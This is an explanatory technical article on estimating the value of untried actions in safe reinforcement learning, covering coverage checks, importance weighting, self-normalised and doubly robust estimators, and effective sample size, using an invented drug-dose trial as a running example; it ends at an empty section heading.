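# Estimating the value of untried actions in safe reinforcement learning

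## What it means to value an action nobody has taken

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program usually learns by taking an action, observing the result and adjusting. This is too dangerous when a bad action can kill a patient or wreck a machine, so the program needs an estimate of an action's value before anyone takes it. Off-policy evaluation tries to provide that estimate from records, using what happened under one way of acting to estimate how well another would do. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2025), in *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning*, rank it among the most fundamental topics in the field.

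### States, actions and values

At each step, the learner observes a state s (such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or a drone's height and speed), takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a single number that scores the immediate result. The state then changes, partly because of the action. An episode is one run of these steps from start to finish. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, π(a|s) = 0.5 means the policy takes action a in state s half the time.

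An action may pay off late, or do its damage late. What counts is therefore the return G, the total reward over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. Chance also plays a part, and the same policy can earn different returns from the same state. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The action value is a little more specific:

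Q(s,a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

Averaging the action values, each weighted by the probability of its action, gives back the value of the state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The definition of Q does not require π or any other policy ever to take action a. An action with probability zero still has an action value, just as a bridge that nobody has overloaded still has a breaking load. The only difficulty is estimating that value.

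### Learning by trial and learning from a log

The simplest way to find Q(s,a) is to take the action in that state many times and average the returns, since the average converges on the true value as the count grows. Most reinforcement learning refines this idea. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard loop, in which a policy acts, the learner uses the resulting experience to improve it, and the improved policy collects more. In offline learning, the learner instead receives a fixed log of states, actions and rewards that some behaviour policy produced, and the new policy acts in the world only after training ends. Health care is the clearest case for this approach. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, and clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained one, but there are already records of treatments that physicians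 chose.

A new policy can only beat the behaviour policy by departing from it somewhere, and each departure raises a "what if" question that the learner cannot answer by trying the action. Levine and colleagues show how much error this can cause even in a favourable setting. They assume that the log supplies the best action for every recorded state, that episodes last H steps, and that a learner trained to copy those actions errs at a rate ε on states like the recorded ones. The best possible bound on its expected mistakes per episode then grows as H²ε. If the learner may act for itself and then receive the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound improves to one that grows as Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, the bound is 100 mistakes per episode for the learner that only copies the log and one for the learner that can also act. The bounds differ because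 a single mistake can carry the copying learner into a state unlike any in the log, where the 1% rate no longer holds, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

The dose example is an invented trial that shows the problem without a sequence of steps. It has 1,000 patients who are alike in every respect that matters. A random draw gave each patient a 60% chance of no drug and a 40% chance of a low dose. A high dose was not an option.

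| Action | Patients | Survived | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Low dose | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| High dose | 0 | no data | no data |

All the patients share one state and each episode lasts one step. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the value of a policy is simply its survival rate. Someone now proposes a target policy that gives half the patients the low dose and half the high dose. Its value is

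V = 0.5 × Q(low dose) + 0.5 × Q(high dose).

The log has 400 outcomes for the low dose and none for the high dose. A trial ten times the size, run the same way, would make the estimate for the low dose more precise but would not improve the estimate for the high dose.

### Safe exploration

Giving the high dose to a few patients to see what happens would be exploration in reinforcement learning terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal given current information but that teach the learner about its environment. The paper points out that common exploration methods ignore potential harm. One method sometimes picks an action at random, and another treats any untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. In an Atari game, the worst result is lost points, but a robot helicopter that explores this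 way may fly into the ground. More sophisticated exploration could do even more damage, because a learner that consistently follows a bad plan can get into worse trouble than one that only makes random moves.

The actions whose value matters most are thus often ones the learner must not try. Google Research's *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should perhaps experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. People easily judge such actions without trying them. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge of tigers to see that the book is safer.

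Engineers at the time mostly supplied that knowledge by hand, for instance by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this could work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but was unlikely to work for a power grid. Other approaches they listed include exploring in simulation, learning from expert demonstrations, asking a human, and exploring freely only where the system can recover from even the worst action. They also briefly mentioned off-policy estimation as a way to make policy changes that are good with high probability.

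The problem also arises outside the laboratory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as limiting the harm caused by the learning process itself. It uses self-driving cars as its example because their makers advertise that they tune their algorithms with data from deployed fleets. In both accidents it discusses, US investigators focused on the lack of adequate safety measures rather than directly on the technical failures. A good estimate of an action's value would not have removed the need for those measures.

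No algorithm can guarantee good performance without some further assumption. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this limit with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which comes from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues. One of two available actions brings unboundedly good rewards and the other unboundedly bad ones. The learner has no information to tell them apart, so it can only guess.

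Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has similar rewards at similar inputs. In their model, the learner sees an input each round and either commits to an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Abstaining is safe but gives no information about what reward committing would have brought. They assume that committing has a positive reward at one familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. If the reward at the familiar input is r, then at distance d it is at least r − Ld. Near the familiar input, this guarantee is enough to justify committing. Farther away, it falls below zero and soon has no practical use.

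Their proof of the limit compares two worlds that both satisfy the assumptions. Committing earns 1 everywhere in the good world and 1 − Ld at distance d in the bad one. When every input lies at distance T, where T is also the number of rounds, a learner that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the bad world, and one that always abstains forgoes a total of T in the good world. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner can estimate an untried action's value only as far as its assumptions link that action to tried ones.

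### Three meanings of "untried"

People use "untried" for situations that have little in common, and a method that is sound in one can be worthless in another.

Sometimes the learner has never taken an action, but the log includes cases where someone else did. A program that has never prescribed the low dose can still use the records of 400 patients who received it. A whole policy can be new in the same sense. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) used records from existing policies to compute a lower bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the performance of a policy that had never run. In a digital marketing test with 100,000 recorded episodes, the behaviour policy had a click-through rate of 0.00432. The 95% confidence lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.00447, and a separate point estimate was 0.00484. Thomas treated 0.00496 as the true rate. The problem here is statistical,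 because the log contains the relevant outcomes in the wrong proportions and the evaluator has to correct for that.

Some actions appear in the log only a few times. Suppose three patients had received the high dose and all three had lived. A treatment that kills half of those who take it would still produce that record one time in eight. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the example of estimating the effect of weekly religious attendance on charitable giving. If few people take up weekly attendance in a given year, that group may be too small to support an estimate. More data of the same kind would help in such cases.

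Sometimes nobody took the action in such a state because the behaviour policy never does, even if the action is common in other states. Clot-dissolving drugs are a familiar treatment for stroke, but under the guidelines that *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* describes, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke are generally not eligible for them. A registry could hold thousands of treated patients but none who arrived that late, and more years of data under the same rule would not add any. Any estimate for late arrivals has to rest on an assumption, such as that they respond as earlier arrivals do, or that the benefit fades with delay at some known rate. The high dose in the dose example is untried in this sense.

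Epidemiologists make a closely related distinction about their positivity assumption, which requires every action to have some chance of occurring in every relevant group of patients. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) divide the assumption into a deterministic and a stochastic form. They relate this division to identifiability, roughly whether unlimited data of this kind would determine the answer, and to estimability, whether the available data are enough.

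The evaluator cannot tell from a zero in the table which of these problems they have. An action that the behaviour policy takes once in a thousand times will be missing from a log of 1,000 records about 37% of the time by chance. To distinguish chance from a rule against the action, the evaluator has to know how the choices were made. The action may also have been impossible. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* mentions hysterectomy in biological males, where there is no outcome to estimate. Most gaps that matter for safety involve actions that somebody could have taken but chose not to, and the better past decision-makers were at avoiding danger, the fewer records of dangerous actions they left.

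### The average and the single case

Q(s,a) is an average over everyone in state s, and even a full log of a well-run experiment gives only that average. In the dose example, survival was ten percentage points higher with the low dose than with no drug. We cannot determine from this difference whether the low dose would have saved a particular patient among the 180 who died without the drug. That is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in one recorded case if another action had been taken.

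*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* gives each person two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it, and defines the individual effect as Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same person, so nobody can observe this difference. The literature calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised experiment can, however, estimate the average effect, which is the expected outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the expected outcome if no one did.

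A drug can affect individual patients in very different ways and still produce the same average. A low dose may save 10% of patients and harm none, while 70% would live and 20% would die with or without it. Or it may save 30% and kill 20% who would otherwise have lived, while the other half would survive either way. In both cases, 70% survive without the drug and 80% survive with it. A trial of any size would look the same in both, because even a full log records only one action for each patient and the others remain untried. The average is enough for someone who only wants the policy with the highest survival rate, but not for someone who has to judge whether withholding the drug caused a particular patient's death, or who thinks a death the drug causes is worse than one it fails to prevent.

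### The order of work

The evaluator first checks which actions the log covers in which states. The two main ways to estimate the value of a covered action are to reweight the logged outcomes to correct for how often each policy takes the action (importance weighting) and to fit a model that predicts outcomes. Where there are no records, the evaluator has to state assumptions and give a range instead of a single number. The range widens if unrecorded reasons may have influenced the logged choices. Questions about a single case also need a causal model.

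The next step is to test the estimator on problems where the answer is known. It makes sense to decide whether the action may run only after this test. A learner that acts while it learns must make that decision at every step, and may use a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of a later safety violation, to make it. The work differs by application because engineers can first run robots and vehicles in simulation, while hospital records may be the only evidence available for treatment policies.

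## Checking whether the log covers the action

A log helps evaluate a target policy only where the behaviour policy sometimes took the actions the target policy would take. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives the exact condition. The behaviour policy π₀ has full support for a target policy π if π₀(a|s) > 0 for every state s and action a with π(a|s) > 0. In the dose example, the log has full support for a policy that splits patients between no drug and the low dose, but not for the proposed policy, which gives half of them the high dose.

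### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Suppose the high dose kills every patient in one world and saves every patient in another, while giving no drug has the same effect in both worlds, as does giving the low dose. The trial never gives the high dose, so any given log is equally likely in both worlds, however many patients the trial enrols. But the proposed policy would save 40% of patients in the first world and 90% in the second. A method that uses only the log must give the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

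Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, call evaluation "hopeless" when the log contains only one action and the new policy always takes another. They also construct a less obvious case with two equally common states, in which the log has plenty of records of every action. The behaviour policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and the target policy does the reverse, so the log has no record of the target policy's action in either state.

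| State | Action | In the log? | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The target policy is worth 0 in world A and 1 in world B, although the logs look the same. Each action makes up half of the log, so counting by action alone would not reveal the gap in coverage. The evaluator needs a count for each action in each state.

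A log is harder to use when the behaviour policy chose its actions based on the state. Langford and colleagues prove that if the logged choices ignore the current state and include every action often enough, an evaluator can estimate the value of any policy, even if the choices followed a fixed schedule with no randomness. Real systems seldom choose this way, and if they follow a fixed rule based on the state, each state has exactly one supported action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of deficient support, in which existing estimators fail drastically. According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), recent methods for deficient support still cannot handle fixed rules like this or entirely new actions. Its own method borrows logs from other domains, such as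 other hospitals or countries, which can only work if outcomes in those domains are informative about outcomes in the target domain.

### Measuring the unsupported share

Inverse propensity scoring is the plain form of importance weighting. A propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy gave to the action it took. The method multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and averages over all n records:

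V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)

With full support, this estimate is right on average. Sachdeva and colleagues work out what happens without it, for problems in which each episode lasts one step:

bias = −E[ Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) ], summing over the unsupported actions in each state

An unsupported action adds π(a|s)Q(s,a) to the policy's true value but nothing to the estimate, because no record of it exists to carry a weight. The bias stays the same size however long the log grows. Nobody can compute it from the log, since it depends on the unknown Q(s,a), but the probability in front of Q is a different matter. The paper defines the support divergence D as the average probability that the target policy puts on unsupported actions, and proves that

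E[average importance weight] = 1 − D.

A supported action appears in the log with probability π₀(a|s) and has weight π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), so it contributes π(a|s) to the expected weight. Summing over the supported actions gives 1 minus the unsupported share. The evaluator needs only the logged propensities and the target policy for this check.

In the dose example, the 600 patients who received no drug have weight 0/0.6 = 0, and the 400 on the low dose have weight 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average weight is (400 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.5, so the proposed policy chooses actions that are not in the log half the time. Across repeated trials of 1,000 patients, this average would typically vary by only about 0.02 by chance.

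The test is less decisive for an action that the behaviour policy takes once in a thousand times, since a log of 1,000 records can easily omit it by chance. If the target policy takes that action half the time, each record of it has a weight of 500. If the log has no such record, the average weight is near 0.5, as it would be if the behaviour policy never took the action.

### What each estimate assumes about the high dose

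The plain estimate for the proposed policy is (320 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.40, or 40% survival. If we instead score death as −1 and survival as 0 for the same patients, the 80 deaths on the low dose give an estimate of −(80 × 1.25)/1,000 = −0.10. A policy's value on this scale is its survival rate minus 1, so the estimated survival rate becomes 90%.

This happens because adding a constant C to every reward adds C to the true value of any policy but C times the average weight to the plain estimate, as Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. They divide the estimate by the average weight, which gives 0.40/0.5 = 0.80 on the first scale and −0.10/0.5 = −0.20 on the second, both of which mean 80% survival.

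| Estimate | Scoring | Result | Implied survival | Hidden assumption about the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | survival 1, death 0 | 0.40 | 40% | kills everyone |
| Plain | survival 0, death −1 | −0.10 | 90% | saves everyone |
| Self-normalised | either | 0.80 or −0.20 | 80% | works exactly as well as the low dose |

The plain estimate gives every unsupported action a reward of zero, which may be the worst score or the best. The self-normalised estimate is consistent, but that makes its assumption easier to miss. No patient in the log took the high dose, so the log gives no more support for 80% than for 40% or 90%.

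*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the log contains only actions that the target policy would never take. The plain estimate is then exactly zero, which is the best possible score if the only reward is −1 for death. Because this estimate never varies, it can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased but noisy one.

Treatment records can also lead a policy to prefer actions that the log barely covers. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The log had almost no untreated patients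 this sick for comparison, so minimal treatment looked better than treatments with known poor results.

### Three remedies

A learner that picks the policy with the highest plain estimate is especially vulnerable to unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, its choice can fall short of the best policy by the full range of rewards times the largest support divergence among the candidates. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions that all earn −1, those actions contribute −0.6 to its true value but nothing to its estimate. Its estimate is therefore −0.1, which ties with the good policy.

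The paper compares three remedies. Action restriction sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and scales up the rest. The proposed dose policy would become "low dose for everyone", with an estimated survival of 80%. Reward extrapolation keeps the policy and fills in a reward for each unsupported action. The conservative version uses the lowest possible reward, which gives 40% survival under either scoring. The regression version uses the prediction of a model fitted to the log. Policy restriction considers only policies whose support divergence is below a chosen limit. It enforces the limit through the average weight, which in practice amounts to shifting all rewards by a constant before optimising. A limit of 0.1 would rule out the proposed dose policy.

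Restricting the actions or the policies suits someone who wants a good policy and does not mind which one, but neither method estimates the value of a specific proposed policy. Only extrapolation does, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on the rewards filled in for untried actions.

The team compared the remedies on two datasets in which they knew the reward of every action. In CIFAR10, a collection of images in ten classes, the policy chooses a class and earns a reward of 1 if the class is correct. In the other, a credit-card fraud detection dataset, they discarded the fraud labels, treated 20 features of each transaction as the state and used the remaining eight as the rewards of eight actions. They then made the behaviour policy increasingly one-sided and set any action probability below 0.01 to zero.

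Plain weighting got worse on both datasets as support shrank. Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made it much worse, as the dose example would suggest. Action restriction also did poorly, although it has no bias from missing support. The team suspects it often removed the best actions. Regression tended to do better than conservative extrapolation. Policy restriction and doubly robust estimation, which combines importance weights with a reward model, did well on both datasets.

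On CIFAR10, policy restriction reached 88.4% accuracy with 43% of actions unsupported and 84.7% with 81% unsupported, compared with 57.4% for the network behind the behaviour policy. The average reward on the credit-card data fell from 0.793 with full support to 0.759 with 80% of actions unsupported, still above the behaviour policy's 0.71. These results depend on a tuning rule that assumes unsupported actions earn about as much as the rarest supported ones. This assumption is mild when the missing actions are labels that a half-trained classifier rated as improbable, but it would be much stronger for a drug dose that doctors had avoided for fear of killing someone.

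The team also deliberately weakened the reward model by training it on fewer and fewer input features. Regression extrapolation, doubly robust estimation and direct use of the model all became substantially less accurate, while policy restriction, which uses no reward model, was unaffected. The doubly robust method normally uses logged outcomes to correct the model's errors, but an unsupported action has no logged outcomes, so the estimate uses the model's prediction uncorrected.

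### Actions with only a few records

A log with full support can still be of little use. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of weak support. At the first, the target policy can take an action that the behaviour policy never takes, and the importance weight is undefined there. At the second, the log's coverage is complete but thin, and the weights have no upper limit. At the third, the two policies have no episodes in common, so no weighting of the log can represent the target policy. When coverage is thin, adding records may improve the estimate only slowly, and the improvement may slow further as episodes get longer.

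Safety questions often come down to a handful of tries in which nothing went wrong. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive what such a record can rule out. If each try carries an independent risk p of harm, the chance of n harmless tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

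For 21 harmless tries the bound is 13.3%, so a risk of one in eight is still compatible with the record. For three harmless tries the bound is 63%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The log has no tries of the high dose (n = 0), so every value of p fits the record equally well and the bound is 100%.

Drug-safety specialists often use the shortcut 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends only for samples above 30. The same framework advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients, since an unrecorded death counts as a harmless try. The formula also assumes that future cases resemble the logged ones. If doctors gave the high dose only to their 21 strongest patients, the 13.3% bound applies only to similarly strong patients.

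### Checks on a real log

The obvious first check is to tabulate how often the log contains each action in each state. For logs with many actions, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, suggest sorting the actions by count and treating those before the steep drop as well supported. They count over all states together, which is reasonable because they assume that each action's reward is a linear function of the state. Without that assumption, a total can mislead, as the example from Langford and colleagues shows. Tran-The and colleagues fill the remaining gaps by trying the unsupported actions, which a safety-critical system is not allowed to do.

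Patients with dozens of measurements must be grouped before they can be counted, and the choice of groups can affect the results. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. It is sensible to repeat the counts under several groupings, including ones that clinicians choose. When actions are continuous, such as a dose in milligrams, the log may contain no exact match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple substitute, the distance from the proposed action to the nearest logged ones. A larger distance means less support.

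The evaluator next checks the propensities. A computer system may have recorded them, but for human decisions the evaluator usually has to fit a model that predicts the action from the state. Common models give every action a probability above zero, even those a guideline forbids, so a fitted propensity of 0.002 does not prove that anyone would take the action. The evaluator has to ask the people who made the decisions what rules they followed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns of logs that mix several behaviour policies without recording which policy produced each action.

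The last check is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as roughly the number of full-information examples that the log provides for the target policy. It equals n, the number of logged records, when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one record carries nearly all the weight.

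In the dose example, n_eff is 500²/625 = 400, a high 40% of the log, although half the proposed policy has no support. Now suppose the trial had given the high dose with probability 1% and the low dose with probability 39%, and that ten and 390 patients received them. The average weight rises to 1 and the plain estimate becomes unbiased, but each high-dose patient has a weight of 50, and n_eff drops to 39. Because n_eff is lower here even though the log now covers both doses, the evaluator should check the average weight first.

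*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) explains why the formula can mislead. The formula is an approximation that leaves out bias, so it can give a high value even when the bias is large. It never falls below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite. It also ignores the outcomes, although the same weights may be adequate for estimating average blood pressure and useless for estimating a small risk of death. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, though a low value is still a good reason to distrust it.

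Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, applied the formula to a learned treatment policy and the records of 44,894 stroke patients. Although the rarest of the six treatments had 761 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the log, compared with a common rule of thumb of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Since the target policy's probability cannot exceed 1, the fitted model must have assigned the physicians' actual choices for that patient a probability of about one in 10¹⁵ or less. The registry has too few records to estimate a probability that small, and Rhee ruled out importance weighting as the main method of evaluation.

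## Reweighting logged outcomes

When the log covers the target policy's actions, one importance weight is enough to correct a one-step record. In a longer episode, each action also affects which states come next, so the correction has to account for the whole sequence of actions.

### From one step to a whole episode

The probability of an episode is the probability of its first state multiplied by two factors for each step. One is the probability that the policy takes the logged action, and the other is the probability that the logged reward and next state follow. The evaluator rarely knows the second factor, but it is the same under both policies. It therefore cancels when we divide the episode's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, which leaves only the importance weights:

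W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H, where w_t = π(a_t|s_t) / π₀(a_t|s_t)

The basic estimate multiplies each episode's return by W and averages over all n episodes. It needs no model of the patient or the machine, and with full support it is unbiased, like the one-step version. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) uses the same idea to estimate an action value Q(s,a), but starts the product one step later because the first action is given and needs no correction.

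Their per-decision estimator removes some unnecessary noise. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on the action at step 8, so there is no reason to multiply it by w₈. Each reward gets only the weights up to its own step:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ over episodes of [w₁r₁ + γw₁w₂r₂ + γ²w₁w₂w₃r₃ + …]

Dropping the later weights does not introduce bias because each of them averages 1 under the behaviour policy, whatever happened before. How much this helps depends on when the rewards arrive. If the only reward is survival at the end of treatment, it is still multiplied by the full product of weights, and the two estimators are identical.

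A third version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, as the self-normalised estimator does for single steps. This weighted estimator is biased. With one logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, however unlikely the target policy was to produce it. The bias shrinks as the log grows. The advantage is that the estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns, and a very large weight distorts it less because the weight also appears in the denominator.

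Combining the two improvements takes some care. Precup and colleagues' weighted per-decision formula divides by the weights of all steps together, which gives an average reward per step, so two steps with a reward of 1 each come out as 1 instead of 2. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) get the correct total by dividing each step's weights by the average weight at that step. They describe this version as the most practical of the family for a single best estimate.

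Precup and colleagues compared their estimators on 100 random problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time, and the behaviour policy chose it either 50% or 20% of the time. The basic estimator was very noisy and slow to improve, and its weighted version did much better. The per-decision estimator did fairly well in the long run at 50% but was slow at 20%. Tree backup did best with more than a few episodes. It uses observed results for the actions taken and its own current estimates for the others, without using the behaviour policy's probabilities. An action that never occurs would therefore keep its initial guess. The comparison does not show how much this matters, because the team left out state–action pairs that never occurred.

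### What long episodes cost

Suppose the behaviour policy picks between actions A and B with a coin toss, and the target policy always picks A. After ten steps, only one episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consists entirely of A. Such episodes each have a weight of 1,024, and all the others have a weight of zero. A log of 10,000 episodes will contain about ten usable ones. With 20 steps, it would take more than ten million episodes to get ten usable ones.

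If half the patients would survive ten steps of A, the basic estimate from 10,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.23. Running the policy itself 10,000 times would reduce that to 0.005. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the number of matching episodes. If A saved everyone and 15 episodes happened to match, the basic estimate would be 15 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 154% survival, while the weighted estimate would be 100%. The per-decision estimator can use about 5,000 episodes for a reward at the first step and 312 for one at the fifth, but only ten for one at the last.

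With less extreme target policies, the same problem appears at longer horizons. If the target policy chooses A 80% of the time instead of always, the average squared weight is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36 per step, and the effective sample size is roughly n/1.36^H. For 10,000 episodes, that is about 460 at ten steps and about one at 30.

In general, no other way of using the weights can avoid this. Uehara and colleagues review the efficiency bound, the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. When outcomes may depend on the entire history and the two policies differ by at least a fixed amount at each step, this bound grows exponentially with episode length. Evaluating long episodes therefore requires either keeping the target policy close to the behaviour policy or assuming more about how the environment works.

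### Correcting a model with the log

One thing an evaluator can add is a fitted model that predicts the return of each action. Predictions from a model are usually less noisy than weighted returns, but they may be wrong by an unknown amount. The doubly robust estimator corrects them with the log. For a single step it is

V̂(s) + w × (r − Q̂(s,a)),

where Q̂ is the model's prediction for an action and V̂(s) is the average prediction over the actions the target policy might take. The bracket is the model's error on the logged action, and w rescales that error to the target policy.

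Jiang and Li extend this to whole episodes by working backwards. Set D to zero after the last step. Then, at each earlier step,

D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × (r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t)).

The corrected value of the next step becomes part of the observed result for the current step, and D₁ is the estimate for the episode. If the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and the log has full support, this estimate is unbiased even when the model is poor. If those probabilities must also be estimated with a fitted model, the estimate still converges to the true value as long as one of the two models is correct, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

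The dose example shows where the protection stops. Suppose a model predicts 75% survival on the low dose and 90% on the high dose, so that its prediction for the proposed policy is 82.5%. The 400 low-dose patients survived at a rate of 80%, five points better than predicted. Each has a weight of 1.25, so the correction is (400 × 1.25 × 0.05)/1,000 = 2.5 points, and the estimate becomes 85%. Now change the prediction for the high dose to 20%. The correction is still 2.5 points and the estimate falls to 50%. In general, the remaining bias for one step is

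bias = E[ Σ π(a|s) (Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)) ], summing over the unsupported actions.

When the log has no records of an action, plain weighting counts its value as zero. A doubly robust estimator uses the model's guess instead, which may be more or less accurate than zero. Such an estimator normally needs only the weights or the model to be correct, but no weight can be correct for an action without records, so the estimate of that action's value depends on the model alone. In a longer episode, the model also has to predict everything that follows the action, because the log contains no record of that either.

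For supported actions, a model helps mainly by lowering variance. Jiang and Li show that a good model removes only the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. The noise in rewards and state changes remains, still multiplied by squared weights. In the ten-step example, even a perfect model would reduce the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.16. Jiang and Li also prove that no unbiased estimator can do better when states are complete histories and nothing else is known.

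If the model is bad, the doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than either the basic or the self-normalised one, as Kallus and Uehara (2019) note in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They propose alternatives that are at least as efficient as all three and, like the self-normalised estimate, stay bounded. The evaluator should also fit the model on different records from those used for the correction. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the log into parts, correct each part with a model fitted to the others, and average the results. With such a split, according to Uehara and colleagues, the doubly robust estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the errors of both fitted components shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. Flexible methods whose errors shrink slowly, such as random forests and neural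 networks, may meet this requirement because it is looser than the usual statistical rate of n^(−1/2). At 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

### Counting visits instead of sequences

The long product of weights treats every earlier action as relevant to the current reward. Often the current state already contains everything that matters about the past, which is called the Markov property. The evaluator can then replace the product with a ratio of visit frequencies:

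μ_t(s,a) = (how often the target policy is in state s taking action a at step t) / (how often the behaviour policy is)

Suppose the state in the ten-step example depends only on the previous action. The reward at step 10 then depends only on the actions at steps 9 and 10. The target policy always takes A at both steps, and the behaviour policy does so a quarter of the time, so the ratio is 4 instead of 1,024. About 2,500 of the 10,000 episodes are now usable for that reward, compared with about ten when the ratio covers all ten steps.

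The evaluator still has to estimate the ratio even when the behaviour policy is known exactly, because visit frequencies also depend on how the environment responds to actions. One way is to average the cumulative weights of all logged episodes that reached a given state. With many states, this becomes a regression that predicts the weight from the state, and the evaluator can fit it one step at a time, using each step's estimate to compute the next. Other methods find ratios that satisfy a balance condition, in which the target policy's visits to each state equal the flow into it from the starting states and from earlier steps.

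Uehara and colleagues show that, under the Markov property and with ratios below a fixed limit, the efficiency bound grows no faster than the square of the episode length, instead of exponentially. *Marginalized Off Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* proves an error bound for a practical estimator, and this bound also depends on the squared ratios at each step rather than on their product. Kallus and Uehara's double reinforcement learning adds a fitted value function to the ratios, as the doubly robust estimator does with the weights. It can reach the efficiency bound and is consistent if either the ratios or the value function is right. If the world also responds in the same way at every step, the evaluator can pool data across steps, and even a single very long episode can be enough.

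The coverage requirement is weaker than for whole sequences, but the log must still contain every combination of state and action that the target policy would visit. The denominator remains zero for the high dose.

The Markov property can also fail dangerously. Suppose A is a drug that causes damage only after many doses, and nobody recorded the build-up. Most of the 2,500 usable patients took A about half the time before the last two steps, so they would look healthier than patients who took it at all ten steps. The ten fully matching episodes contain the relevant evidence, but the ratio gives them no extra weight. Uehara and colleagues mention statistical tests of the Markov property, but with ten fully matching episodes in the log, a test would have little chance of detecting harm that appears only after ten doses.

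Proofs for fitted ratios also usually assume that the chosen family of functions contains the true ratio, and that a second family can represent the result of updating any candidate. Recent work, including *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026), tries to do without the second kind of condition, known as completeness.

### Turning an estimate into a lower bound

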